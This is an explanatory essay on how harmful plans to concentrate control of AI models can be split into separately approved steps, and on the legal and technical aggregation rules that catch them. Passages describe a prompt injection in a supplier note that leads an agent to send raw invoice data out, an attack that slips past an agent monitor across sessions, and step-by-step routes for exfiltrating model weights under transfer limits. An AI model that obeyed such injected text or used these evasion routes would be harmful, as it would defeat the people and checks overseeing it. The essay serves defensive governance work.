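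Google recommends this approach in its book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020). The designers of the Unix operating system held that each program should do one thing well, and the book applies this rule to the interfaces through which people and programs control large computer systems. It advises system designers to build small functions instead of open-ended interactive sessions, so that they can give each person only the access a task needs.

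Small functions help joint approval mainly by making requests easier to understand. The researcher in the earlier example could use a tool that takes a version of the model and a file of questions and returns the answers. The approvers would know that she could not alter or copy the model, and could spend their time reviewing the questions.

In the attention model, the 5 in the formula reflects how long approvers need to understand a request. If better tools reduced it to 1, half a minute of review would catch 39% of harmful requests instead of 10%. A 39% catch rate is still too low for a model that could help someone seize power, but the improvement requires no extra approvers or review time.

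Approvers have to trust that a tool does only what its name suggests, because they can't check this every time. Reviewers should therefore examine the tool thoroughly once, especially its options, and any later change to it should need joint approval too. For example, if a restart tool has an option to run a command first, someone with approval for a restart could use that option to do anything they could do in an open session.

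Narrow tools also take time to build, and nobody can build one for every fault in advance. When a server fails in an unexpected way, an engineer may need an open session to find out why. The approvers can limit the session to one machine and one hour, and a second engineer should watch it live and be able to end it.

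## How can a harmful plan be made of steps that each deserve approval?

Suppose a company discovers that its chief executive has sole use of a powerful model that nobody has tested. He produces a signed approval for every step he took to get it. The approvers were honest and qualified, and had time to read each request. He argues that since they rightly approved every step, they rightly approved the result.

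A plan can be unacceptable even when each of its steps is acceptable, but his argument assumes otherwise. Two medicines may each be safe alone, but a doctor who prescribes them together can kill the patient.

The executive might reply that a step isn't acceptable if it contributes to something harmful. That would make his assumption true, but the approvals in his folder would no longer show that each step was acceptable. An approver can judge a step that way only by knowing what else he will do, and his approvers knew only what each request contained. Their signatures show that they made reasonable decisions about separate requests, but nobody decided whether he should have the model to himself.

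People can split a plan by keeping the amount in each step below a limit, combining pieces that do harm only together, moving so gradually that no single change stands out, or sending the steps to approvers who don't see each other's work. One plan can use several of these methods, and the result can be harmful even if nobody intended harm.

### Amounts below a limit

Suppose a company requires a second signature for any payment above $1 million. Someone who wants to move $40 million could make fifty payments of $800,000, and nobody else would have to agree. The company chose the limit because it could tolerate losing one payment of that size, but not fifty. Limits on how many chips a team may use, or how many drones an officer may command, have the same weakness.

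Checking the running total of an agent's actions can catch harm that checking each action misses. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a calendar task in which the user had consented to only a limited amount of disclosure. The agent, running on Qwen3-30B, disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs, although the rules allowed each disclosure. Comparing each action with the user's stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. Counting what the agent had already disclosed prevented all the failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

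A second model never disclosed too much, so the size of the problem depends on the model. The task was also artificial and involved something that could be counted. A company can add up payments or chips fairly easily, but it has no common unit for measuring both an exemption from testing and a seat on a committee.

### Pieces that do harm only together

Suppose a research team makes two requests. Request A is to put a model without guardrails on an isolated machine, and request B is to connect that machine to the internet. The company scores each outcome by its value to the company and the public.

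| What the company approves | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A alone | +2 |
| B alone | +2 |
| Both | −10 |

Approvers who judge each request in isolation compare it with doing nothing. Each request looks worth +2, so they approve both and expect +4. The company gets −10 instead, because a model that will help with anything can now reach outside computers. The difference of 14 comes from the interaction between the steps, so the approvers can't find it by studying either request more closely on its own.

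Approvers who know that the team already has the model will compare +2 with −10 and refuse the connection. This prevents the harm but may not give the best result. If B alone were worth +5, and the company could not undo A, it would be left with +2. Someone who had seen both requests at the start would have approved only B.

Approvers also can't check every combination of actions, because twenty approved actions form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. It is more practical to start from a few outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as one person having private use of its best model, and ask whether a new request would bring any of them closer.

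A constitution can be harmful even when each of its rules is accepted in some other country. In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Kim Lane Scheppele, who studies how elected leaders dismantle democracies, describes leaders who collect rules that each exist in some respectable democracy and combine them so that nobody can check their power. She named the result after Frankenstein's monster, which was assembled from parts of ordinary bodies. Anyone who objects to one of the rules then has to explain why it is acceptable abroad.

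Hungary is her main case. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and about two thirds of the seats in parliament, which let it change any part of the constitution with a single vote. A clause in the constitution required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new one. Fidesz didn't have four fifths of the seats, but it needed only two thirds to delete the clause. Removing the requirement took fewer votes than meeting it, which is the weakness described earlier for joint approval.

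Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* shows how a rule can become harmful when a government copies it without the rules around it. Hungary's new electoral districts differed in size by up to 25%, and the government could point out that Germany tolerated the same variation. But Germany fills half of its parliament from party lists, using them to bring each party's seats back into line with its votes. Hungary combined the unequal districts with an Italian rule that gave the winning party extra seats. This produced one of the least proportional electoral systems in Europe.

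Another combination of rules could have forced a future government out of office. Fidesz created a three-member council that could veto any budget that added to the national debt, as almost any budget would. Its parliamentary majority chose two members, and a president from Fidesz chose the third. Under a separate rule, the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by March 31. If another party won an election, the council could veto its budget just before the deadline and the president could call a new election. They could repeat this every year until voters elected a government that Fidesz accepted. Scheppele concedes that Fidesz may have created this combination by accident while trying to control spending.

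An older case did far more damage. Article 25 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president dissolve parliament, as long as an election followed within 60 days. Article 48 let him take emergency powers, which parliament could cancel. In 1933 President Hindenburg, on Hitler's advice, dissolved parliament and then used the emergency powers before the election, when there was no parliament to cancel them.

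An approver may also be unable to tell what a single step is for. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* describes how Orbán and Turkey's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, each added judges to his country's constitutional court while giving it many more cases. A busier court needs more judges, but the leader who appoints them can also gain control of it. Critics disagreed about whether the changes strengthened the courts or captured them.

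Hungary is an imperfect comparison for joint approval, because Fidesz could pass every rule without anyone else's consent. The case is better evidence that outsiders struggle to recognise a harmful combination of rules than that approvers would have allowed it. Orbán has now lost an election despite those rules, but undoing them will take longer. The European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary* lists the constitutional court, judicial checks and the election law as the places to start.

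Finding combinations like these used to require skilled lawyers who knew the laws of many countries. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to help power-seekers find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. An executive with exclusive use of such a system could search his company's rules for similar weaknesses faster than the people who review his requests could.

### Drift

Drift happens when approvers compare each request only with the current arrangement. Suppose an executive's own research group may use 10,000 of the company's chips, and every week it asks for 1% more. An increase of 1% seems too small to argue about, so the approvers agree each time. After fifty approvals the number of chips is

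10,000 × 1.01^50 ≈ 16,446

which is about 64% more than the group started with. The total exceeds 50% because each increase applies to a larger number. If the approvers had compared every request with the original 10,000 and allowed at most 25% more, they would have refused the 23rd request.

*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without causing a major war, traces the name salami-slicing to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader in the late 1940s. He claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their parties, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

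Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, applied the idea to the Cold War. A country could start with an intrusion "too small to provoke a reaction" and increase it so gradually that its opponent never faced a sudden challenge. He compared this to a child testing a parent's orders, in a passage quoted by the commentary site Athenarium. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up and wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

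*Salami Tactics* models the method as a game between two states. One state takes a small gain without asking, and its rival must either accept the loss or retaliate to try to reverse it. The method is most attractive when the state can take the gain easily and expects more to follow, and when its rival would lose a lot by retaliating, has little chance of reversing the loss and doesn't fear further demands. States seem to prefer it to open threats. The article cites research finding that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by simply taking it than by threatening.

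Under joint approval, an approver is in a better position than a government defending its territory. The government must start a fight to get back a village it has lost, but the approver can stop a request by not signing it. This advantage shrinks if refusing could harm her, as it may when the requester controls her career. She has no advantage over steps too small to need a signature.

She may also find that each approval makes the next refusal harder to justify. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling imagines that the United States lets the Soviet Union take California and then fights for Texas. He writes that the Soviets could fairly complain that the Americans, by giving up California, had practically told them they could have Texas. He thought a country could treat its homeland as inviolable only if it knew exactly where the homeland ended and no territory was partly homeland. Similarly,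 an approver can defend a rule that no executive may have private use of a model more easily than a rule that only a few may, because once she has approved five users, she has to explain why she is refusing a sixth.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests that approvers may not be able to stop drift even if they know the full history. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), a man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. Each increase is too small for him to feel, but the highest settings cause excruciating pain.

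Every week he has a good reason to move up a setting, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always does so, he ends up in agony with $10 million that he would gladly give back to be rid of the pain. In the version that *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes, he isn't acting out of ignorance, because he can compare all the settings once a week and knows what the high ones feel like.

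An approver who knows the full history can be in the same position. At the fiftieth request, she may see that the executive's group has far too many chips. But if the company can't take any back, refusing leaves the group with 16,283 chips and approving gives it 16,446, and the extra 163 may be useful.

Quinn answers that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he made his plan sensibly and correctly foresaw what he would later want, he should still stop there, even though he would then prefer to take one more step.

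One objection is that a thousand steps could not add up to agony unless some of them made him worse off, even if he didn't notice. If he could measure these small losses, he could stop when they outweighed the money, without having to commit to a stopping point in advance. The objection may be right about pain, but it is harder to apply to power. Approvers can count chips, but they can't reliably measure how much each extra chip helps an executive escape control. They would probably do better to set a fixed limit before the requests begin.

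A series of steps can drift toward a harmful outcome without anyone planning it. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible scenarios start with someone who wants much less power than he eventually takes. If the approvers ask him at the start about his aims, he can honestly say he has no plan to seize power.

### Approvers who see only their own part

If the steps go to different approvers, none of them learns the history of earlier steps. Something like this happened at the Venice Commission, a body of legal experts that advises European governments on constitutions. Scheppele describes how it sent separate teams to review Hungary's laws on the media, the courts, elections, prosecutors, religious organisations and freedom of information. One team followed the constitution and its amendments throughout, but the other laws went to other experts. She thinks each team did excellent work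 on its own subject. But the teams were told to review one law at a time, so none was responsible for spotting a dangerous interaction between two laws. The commission could only advise, so a better overview might still not have stopped Orbán.

An AI company can make the same mistake through ordinary paperwork. Suppose a senior executive wants an AI assistant to help him plan the company's strategy. Over three months he makes four requests to four offices.

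| Office | What it approves | Its reason | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | An exemption from the full evaluation | Only five people will use the prototype | The model will learn from ordinary business documents |
| Data committee | A waiver to train the model on confidential files about staff, directors and officials | The assistant must understand the company's affairs | The safety committee will test the model before anyone uses it |
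| Security office | Access to the company's most capable model for the executive and four of his staff | Strategic planning needs a capable model | The access is for a short trial |
| Release board | Internal release, with no end date | The other three offices have approved the project | One of them has examined it as a whole |

Each office's decision is defensible given what it knew. Together the decisions give one executive a very capable adviser that has learned his colleagues' secrets, that nobody has fully tested and that only he and his staff can use. This is a small version of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The safety committee would probably have refused the exemption if it had known about the confidential files, and the data committee would probably have refused the waiver if it had known about the exemption.

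If each of the four offices requires two signatures, eight people have approved the project. Requiring three would add four people who see the same incomplete requests. Extra approvers help when the first two might overlook something in a request, but here the danger comes from combining the steps, and none of the requests describes the combination.

The executive may be preparing to take control of the company, or he may only want good advice. The four forms would look the same in either case. Even if his motives are innocent, he might use the assistant differently after a dispute with the board, and his successor would inherit it.

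### What a check on one run cannot catch

An approver who sees every step of a task may still miss a violation, because some rules concern how several tasks compare. Pandey and colleagues prove this for software that checks everything an AI agent does on a task, one task at a time.

One example is an assistant that schedules meetings. It may tell outsiders when its user is free, but the reasons she is busy must not influence which slots it offers them. In one run she has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run the same slots are free, but the meeting is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own, and only comparing the two runs shows that the offer changed with the confidential reason she was busy.

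Any single run, taken by itself, obeys a rule of this kind, because there is no other run for it to differ from. A check that examines only one run and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, so it catches no violations, however sophisticated it is.

The condition about false alarms is essential because a check confined to one run could otherwise catch violations by blocking almost everything the assistant sends after reading the calendar, including many innocent messages. Pandey and colleagues give designers three ways to detect violations: accept the false alarms, compare runs as they happen, or audit them afterwards. Designers can also prevent violations by having the assistant write its offer from a version of the calendar that leaves out the reasons.

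The researchers also tested nine language models as judges. When the judges saw the actions one at a time, eight approved every action in all 30 trials. The ninth objected in three trials, but it also objected in one of 30 trials where nothing was wrong. When the judges saw both runs together, eight found the violation every time and the other found it in 17 of 30 trials. The researchers also surveyed six agent safeguards and found none that compares runs, but they relied on published descriptions and did not test the software.

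The tasks were small and artificial, and an audit of one widely used model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no leak of this kind in 80 trials. When a model's answers vary by chance, comparing runs gives only statistical evidence, because two answers may differ by coincidence. The experiments therefore don't show how often real agents break such rules, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

Human approvers face a similar limit. Suppose a company forbids its staff to favour the chief executive's friends when they give outsiders early access to a model. An approver sees that a company run by one of those friends meets the published criteria, so she approves its application. Her decision looks fine by itself. To discover favouritism, someone has to compare that application with those the staff rejected from similar companies.

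The political misuse mentioned earlier may show only across many sessions, and an approver can miss it because each session can look like lawful work. A president's aide might ask a model to summarise the law on emergency powers, and a month later ask which officials have resisted orders in the past. A historian might ask the same questions. Someone who can read the aide's whole history is more likely to notice the danger, but may still not be sure.

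### Is splitting too costly to work?

Splitting a plan might make it harder to carry out, because each extra request gives someone another chance to refuse it or become suspicious, and the log records every request.

An example with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Suppose an open request for the whole plan has a 10% chance of success. If the requester splits the plan into 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing him, he succeeds 36% of the time. With 50 steps at the same risk, his chance falls to 8%, and he would do better to ask openly. But if those 50 smaller steps attract less attention and each carries only a 1% risk, he succeeds about 60% of the time. Splitting the plan into more steps therefore helps the requester only if the risk at each step falls fast enough as the steps get smaller.

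The risks may not be independent either. According to *Salami Tactics*, frequent and brazen steps make a rival more likely to conclude that the aggressor will not stop. Approvers who notice a pattern will examine the next request more closely, so a hurried plan is riskier for the planner than these figures indicate. A slow plan may be safer for the planner if new approvers replace those who remember the early steps.

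Splitting a harmful plan into separate requests may be little burden for a senior executive. His staff write the requests as part of their jobs, and most of the steps benefit the company even if he never completes the plan. If one office refuses a request, he can revise it and try again next year. In a case of honest drift, where no one intends the harmful result, there is no plan to expose.

A record also helps only if someone reads the entries together, early enough, and has the power to stop the next step. Hungary made its changes through published laws, which European institutions examined while Fidesz was still passing more. Scheppele finds that foreign governments and institutions responded much more strongly to Poland, where the government openly refused to publish court rulings it disliked. Hungary's constitution was harder to condemn because critics had to explain how dozens of permitted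 rules worked together, instead of pointing to one rule broken in public.

In the company with four offices, the requests may sit in four filing systems, and people already short of time would have to piece them together. The record would still deter an engineer who expects her employer or a court to punish her. It would deter the executive much less if succeeding would give him control over the people who could punish him.

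## What rules catch a plan that has been split?

A company can catch a split plan with an aggregation rule, which means treating related steps as one request when it decides whether they need approval. Whoever writes the rule must decide what links the steps, how far back to look, and whether anyone has to prove that the splitting was deliberate. Bank regulators, public purchasing officials, environmental courts and tax courts have dealt with splitting for decades, and they settle these points differently.

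### Cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer with $30,000 might try to avoid the report by making four deposits of $7,500. But the federal rule *Aggregation* (eCFR) requires the bank to treat deposits across its domestic branches as one transaction if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank doesn't have to find out why the customer split the money.

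Because the rule covers only one day, the customer could avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up transactions to evade a report, a practice known as structuring. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, explains in its ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) that banks do not add up deposits from different days, but that those deposits are still structuring if the customer meant to avoid a report. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offender also breaks another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

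In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that, besides that purpose, prosecutors must prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, because structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". The defendant, a gambler who owed a casino $160,000, had bought cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks. Many pending prosecutions collapsed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, and Congress removed the extra requirement later that year.

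Deposits just under the threshold are weak evidence that a customer is splitting cash on purpose, since a shop might take in that much. The FFIEC's *Structuring*, guidance from a council of bank regulators, tells banks not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. FinCEN (2025) adds that amounts near the threshold do not by themselves oblige a bank to report the customer as suspicious.

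An AI company could copy this combination. One rule would automatically send certain series of requests to a second person for review, and a separate ban on deliberate splitting would cover the cases that rule missed. Only the ban should require proof of intent, because dismissing an innocent engineer harms her far more than holding her request for an afternoon.

Penalties for splitting can fall mainly on people other than their intended targets. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) found in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) that tax investigators had used the structuring law mainly against people and businesses with legal income. Legal funds were involved in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where the inspector general could determine the source, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity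 when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. Structuring legal money is still a crime, so these people may have broken the law. But under the tax authority's own procedures, the purpose of the seizures was to disrupt criminal enterprises.

Changing the reporting threshold doesn't stop people from splitting transactions. From September 2026 to March 2027, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN is already encouraging them to report customers who seem to be staying under $1,000, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). Elsewhere the threshold is $10,000. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would raise it to $30,000, and the Treasury is considering its own increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules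 for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A higher threshold means fewer reports on honest customers, but it also lets dishonest ones move more money in each unreported transaction.

### Public purchases and Irish peat

Public bodies usually have to let companies compete for large contracts. An official who wants to give the work to a friend can avoid this by dividing one large purchase into several small ones. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation has long barred officials from breaking up a purchase merely to stay under a threshold, so whether a split is allowed depends on the official's reason for it.

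The European Union's 2014 procurement directive puts more of the burden on officials. Unless they have objective reasons, they may not split a purchase if the effect is to avoid the directive, and nobody has to prove that they intended this. They must estimate the value of recurring contracts over a year, so they can't avoid the rules by buying the same thing every month.

Under the directive, a public body must normally add up the purchases of all its units, but a unit that is independently responsible for its own buying may count only its own purchases. This exception may suit a school with a separate budget. In an AI company, it would create a loophole, because each office would count only the requests it receives. The executive in the earlier example got his private assistant this way.

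Environmental law can take account of the combined effect of several projects even when different people carry them out. Irish law required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only if a project covered at least 50 hectares, so any number of smaller projects could gradually damage a bog without one. In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96), the EU's Court of Justice held in 1999 that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting thresholds without regard to the location and cumulative effect of projects, and had failed to ensure that developers could not avoid assessment by splitting them. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had been assessed, although mechanised digging was destroying bogs of conservation value. The Commission didn't have to prove that any developer had split a project deliberately.

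A rule based on effects can therefore catch gradual change that nobody planned. For example, an AI company could use one to protect the board's ability to overrule the chief executive. Every request that weakened this ability would count toward the total, whoever made it. Influence is harder to measure than land area, though.

| Rule | What links the steps | Period | Must someone prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
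| US cash reports | The bank knows they are by or for the same person | One business day | No |
| US structuring offence | The purpose of evading a report | No fixed period | Yes |
| US public purchasing | They are parts of one purchase | No fixed period | Yes, that officials divided it merely to stay under a threshold |
| EU public purchasing | They are parts of one purchase, or similar contracts that recur | A year for recurring contracts | No, but officials may justify the division |
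| EU environmental assessment | Their combined effect on the environment | No fixed period | No |
| US step-transaction doctrine | An obligation, dependence on each other, or a planned result | No fixed period | Only for a planned result |

### Three tax tests and the executive's four requests

The step-transaction doctrine lets American courts treat several steps as one transaction for tax purposes. Taxpayers sometimes add steps to a transaction to reduce the tax on it, and courts use three tests to decide whether to disregard those steps.

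Under the binding commitment test, a court treats the steps as one transaction if the taxpayer was already legally obliged to take the later ones when he took the first. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company had distributed shares in two batches about two years apart, and the Supreme Court would not treat them as one distribution because nothing had bound the company to make the second.

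The mutual interdependence test is met if some steps would have been pointless without the others. The end result test is met if the taxpayer intended from the start to reach the final result by taking all the steps. In *True v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court explained that the end result test requires only an intent to reach the result, not an intent to avoid tax.

The executive made four requests, and the tests link them differently.

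| Request | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the full evaluation | Separate | Linked, because it is pointless unless someone will use the assistant | Linked |
| Training on confidential files | Separate | Linked, because he needs the training only for the assistant | Linked |
| Access to the most capable model | Separate | Probably separate, because he could use it for ordinary planning | Linked |
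| Internal release | Separate | Linked, because without the assistant there is nothing to release | Linked |

The binding commitment test links none of the requests, because nothing obliged the executive to ask for the confidential files after he got the exemption. It would link them if the company had already signed a contract with a supplier for the whole project. The test is easy for an approver to apply, but a requester can defeat it simply by making no binding commitments.

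Mutual interdependence links three requests but probably leaves out access to the most capable model, which adds much of the danger. An approver could reply that the assistant would not be worth building on a weaker model. Whether the access counts as linked then depends on how she describes the project, and the executive's staff will have written the description she reads.

The end result test links all four requests, because he wanted the assistant from the start. The approvers don't have to decide whether he also wanted to take control of the company. But if he had first requested the model for ordinary planning and thought of using the files two months later, the test would leave out his first request, even though he would end up with the same assistant.

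A court applies these tests afterwards, with evidence from both sides, but an approver has to decide beforehand, and the executive knows his own intentions much better than she does. She should therefore need less proof than a court. If any test except binding commitment gives her a reason to link the requests, or if their combined effect is one the company wants to prevent, she should review them together, though she can still approve them all.

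### A limit on the total

When the company can count what it is protecting, it can avoid most of these arguments by limiting the total. Suppose a gate requires a second signature for any transfer of 10 gigabytes (GB) or more out of the secure network, and a model's weights take up 1,000 GB. Someone could move just under 10 GB a day without a second signature and have the whole model in about 100 days.

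Now suppose the company also requires joint approval for anything beyond 20 GB in any 90 days. The thief needs fifty batches of 20 GB, with 90 days between one batch and the next:

(1,000 / 20 − 1) × 90 = 4,410 days

That is about 12 years, by which time the model would probably be worth very little.

The count must cover any 90-day period, not each calendar quarter. If it restarted every quarter, he could take 20 GB on March 31 and another 20 GB on April 1. This would hardly speed up the theft of a 1,000 GB model, but it would give him all of a 40 GB model in two days.

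He could also shrink the model from 1,000 GB to 250 GB by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, as developers often do, though this somewhat reduces its quality. He would then need 13 batches and about three years. Ten employees with separate limits could take the full model in 360 days, or the smaller version in 90.

The limit should therefore apply to everything that leaves the network where the model is kept, whoever moves it. But honest staff would then use up one another's allowance. If 100 engineers each export 1 GB of test results in 90 days, their total is five times the 20 GB limit. The company could reduce this problem by letting them export results only through a tool limited to scores and short answers, and applying the 20 GB limit to everything else.

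A fixed limit also stops the drift in chips described earlier. But a limit on gigabytes wouldn't protect a list of the executive's opponents, because the list might fit in an email.

### Access that depends on history

When the danger comes from combining information, a rule can make what people may open depend on what they have already opened. The best-known version is the Chinese Wall model, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989. They designed it for consultants who advise competing companies and might pass one client's secrets to another.

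The model groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict class. A new consultant may open any company's files. Once she has opened one oil company's files, she can't open a rival oil company's, but she can still open a bank's. In general, she may open a file only if she has already opened that company's files or has opened none in its conflict class.

This rule alone would still let one person pass a company's secrets to someone who isn't allowed to read them. Suppose Alice may read the files of oil company A and a bank, and Bob may read those of oil company B and the same bank. Alice could copy A's secrets into the bank's files, where Bob would find them. Brewer and Nash therefore allow a consultant to write to a company's files only if she can't read confidential files from any other company. This is quite restrictive, since someone who reads confidential files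 from two companies can't write to either.

An AI company could put things that are dangerous together into one conflict class. If untested models and confidential files about directors were in the same class, an executive could have access to either but not both. The rule would work whatever order he asked in, and nobody would have to guess his intentions. The company would have to treat him and his staff as one person, because he might otherwise have an assistant open the files for him.

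The company also has to identify the dangerous combinations in advance, and some of them will have legitimate uses. A safety team may need both an untested model and confidential files to test whether the model leaks secrets. Requests like that should go to joint approval, and the approvers should see both parts of the combination.

### Showing approvers the combined effect

Approvers who can look up earlier steps may still fail to work out their combined effect. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen that does more of that work for them. In their example, a user tells an AI agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.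 The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

The screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the file came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the records behind that statement. Software produces these records by tracking which files the agent used to make others, without relying on the agent's own account.

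The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
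| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the combined effect is uncertain, because only 20 people used each screen. After adjustment, the new screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. A careful planner would try to create such a chain. Real approvers would also see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers, which would probably make them less alert.

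Hossain and colleagues also tested the tracking software without human approvers. It flagged 107 of 120 harmful steps. When it could block actions, runs in which one agent did something unauthorized fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. The software recognised 69 of 80 harmful combinations with its memory of earlier steps, but only 16 without it. When some records were missing, the agent finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks, because the software blocked whatever it could not verify.

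The design depends on someone stating at the start what must not happen. In the invoice example, the user does this, and the software protects him from his agent. An executive seeking power won't write a restriction against himself, so the board or another independent body would have to write it.

### Permissions that narrow

AI agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, which creates another way to split a plan. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that permissions shrink each time this happens, much as in Besanson's design. Muruaga describes a set of permissions as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources an agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the kinds of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions it may not combine. If the agent handing over the task has permissions S₁, and the role of the agent receiving it allows S₂, the receiving agent gets

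(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When an agent delegates work to a helper, the helper may use only the resources, actions and data allowed to both agents, and it inherits every combination banned for either. For example, an agent that may not both read confidential files and send outside email can't get around the ban by having a helper send the email. Software outside the AI model records earlier actions and checks each new one against that record.

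Muruaga proves that this prevents every harmful outcome that needs a banned pair, provided the list of pairs is complete and the software checks actions one at a time. His system blocked all 544 simulated attempts to steal data in a public test set, but 39.9% succeeded when he removed one pair from the list. Some attacks can avoid a banned pair by adding a step in between, so the system can also ban longer sequences.

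In another test, he inserted the attacker's command into the agent's work as if the attacker had taken over the model. Without the system, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it. The system also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when the system simply refused them.

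The system doesn't stop a single harmful action that the agent has permission to take. It also loses its record of earlier actions when a session ends. In one of Muruaga's own tests, an attacker read the data in one session and sent it out in another, and the system allowed it. An executive could easily do the same over three months. Narrowing also restrains helpers more than it restrains the executive, because the executive may start with permission to do almost everything.

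### Who should look at the whole plan?

Software can add up quantities and check actions against a list of banned combinations, but someone still has to decide whether one person should have a private assistant trained on his colleagues' secrets. The company could have someone approve the whole plan first, assign an approver to follow each project throughout, keep one register for all its committees, or periodically compare the present arrangement with the original. Each catches some forms of splitting better than others.

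| Remedy | Amounts below a limit | Pieces harmful only together | Drift | Approvers who see only their part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole plan | Yes, if the plan states the total | Yes, if it includes every piece | Only if changes need new approval | Yes |
| One approver throughout | Only if small steps reach her | Usually | Only if she compares each step with the start | Yes, within one project |
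| Shared register | Yes, if it includes small steps | Only if someone checks for combinations | Only if it keeps the original figures | Yes |
| Review against the original baseline | Yes, but perhaps too late | Sometimes, but perhaps too late | Yes | Yes, if it covers every office |

Requiring approval of the whole plan would probably have exposed the executive's project, because he would have had to make all four requests together and any competent board would have asked questions. But he might leave something out or not have a complete plan yet, so the approval should cover only the steps he lists, and any change to the users, the training data or the tests should send him back to the same approvers. The dangerous steps should also keep their own gates. Otherwise, approving the plan would amount to a broad mandate.

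A single approver who stays with the project remembers what the team's leader said in March when he asks for something different in June. But after a year of working with the team, the approver may feel part of it, and if she leaves, the project loses most of what she knows. The company could assign two approvers and replace them at different times, so that one always knows the history.

A shared register doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Each entry should record who will benefit, because the executive's staff may file his requests under their own names. It should also record the model, the data, the end date and any earlier approval the request relies on. If earlier approvals had been listed, the release board would have discovered that nobody had examined the project as a whole. The register must include actions too small to need approval, or it will miss the steps that someone has kept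 below the limit.

Periodic review is the best remedy for drift, as long as the baseline stays fixed. In the earlier example, a group with 10,000 chips asked for 1% more every week. Suppose reviewers check every 13 weeks and object to growth of more than 25%. If they compare the group with the previous review, they find growth of about 14% each time and never object, and after two years the group has about 28,100 chips. If they compare it with the original 10,000, they find 12,953 chips at the second review and stop the growth there.

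A company that can adopt only two of these remedies should probably choose the register and the fixed baseline, since neither requires the executive to reveal his plan. They work less well against actions that become irreversible between reviews, so large projects and anything involving the most capable model should also need approval as a whole before they start.

### The costs of linking

Any rule loose enough to catch a careful planner will also link innocent work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles 10,000 requests a year and its rule wrongly flags 2% of them for a full review costing $4,000. False alarms then cost the company $800,000 a year. If the reviews stop one $100 million theft in twenty years, they save an average of $5 million a year, far more than the false alarms cost. But engineers who keep having to explain ordinary work will start looking for ways to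 keep it out of the register.

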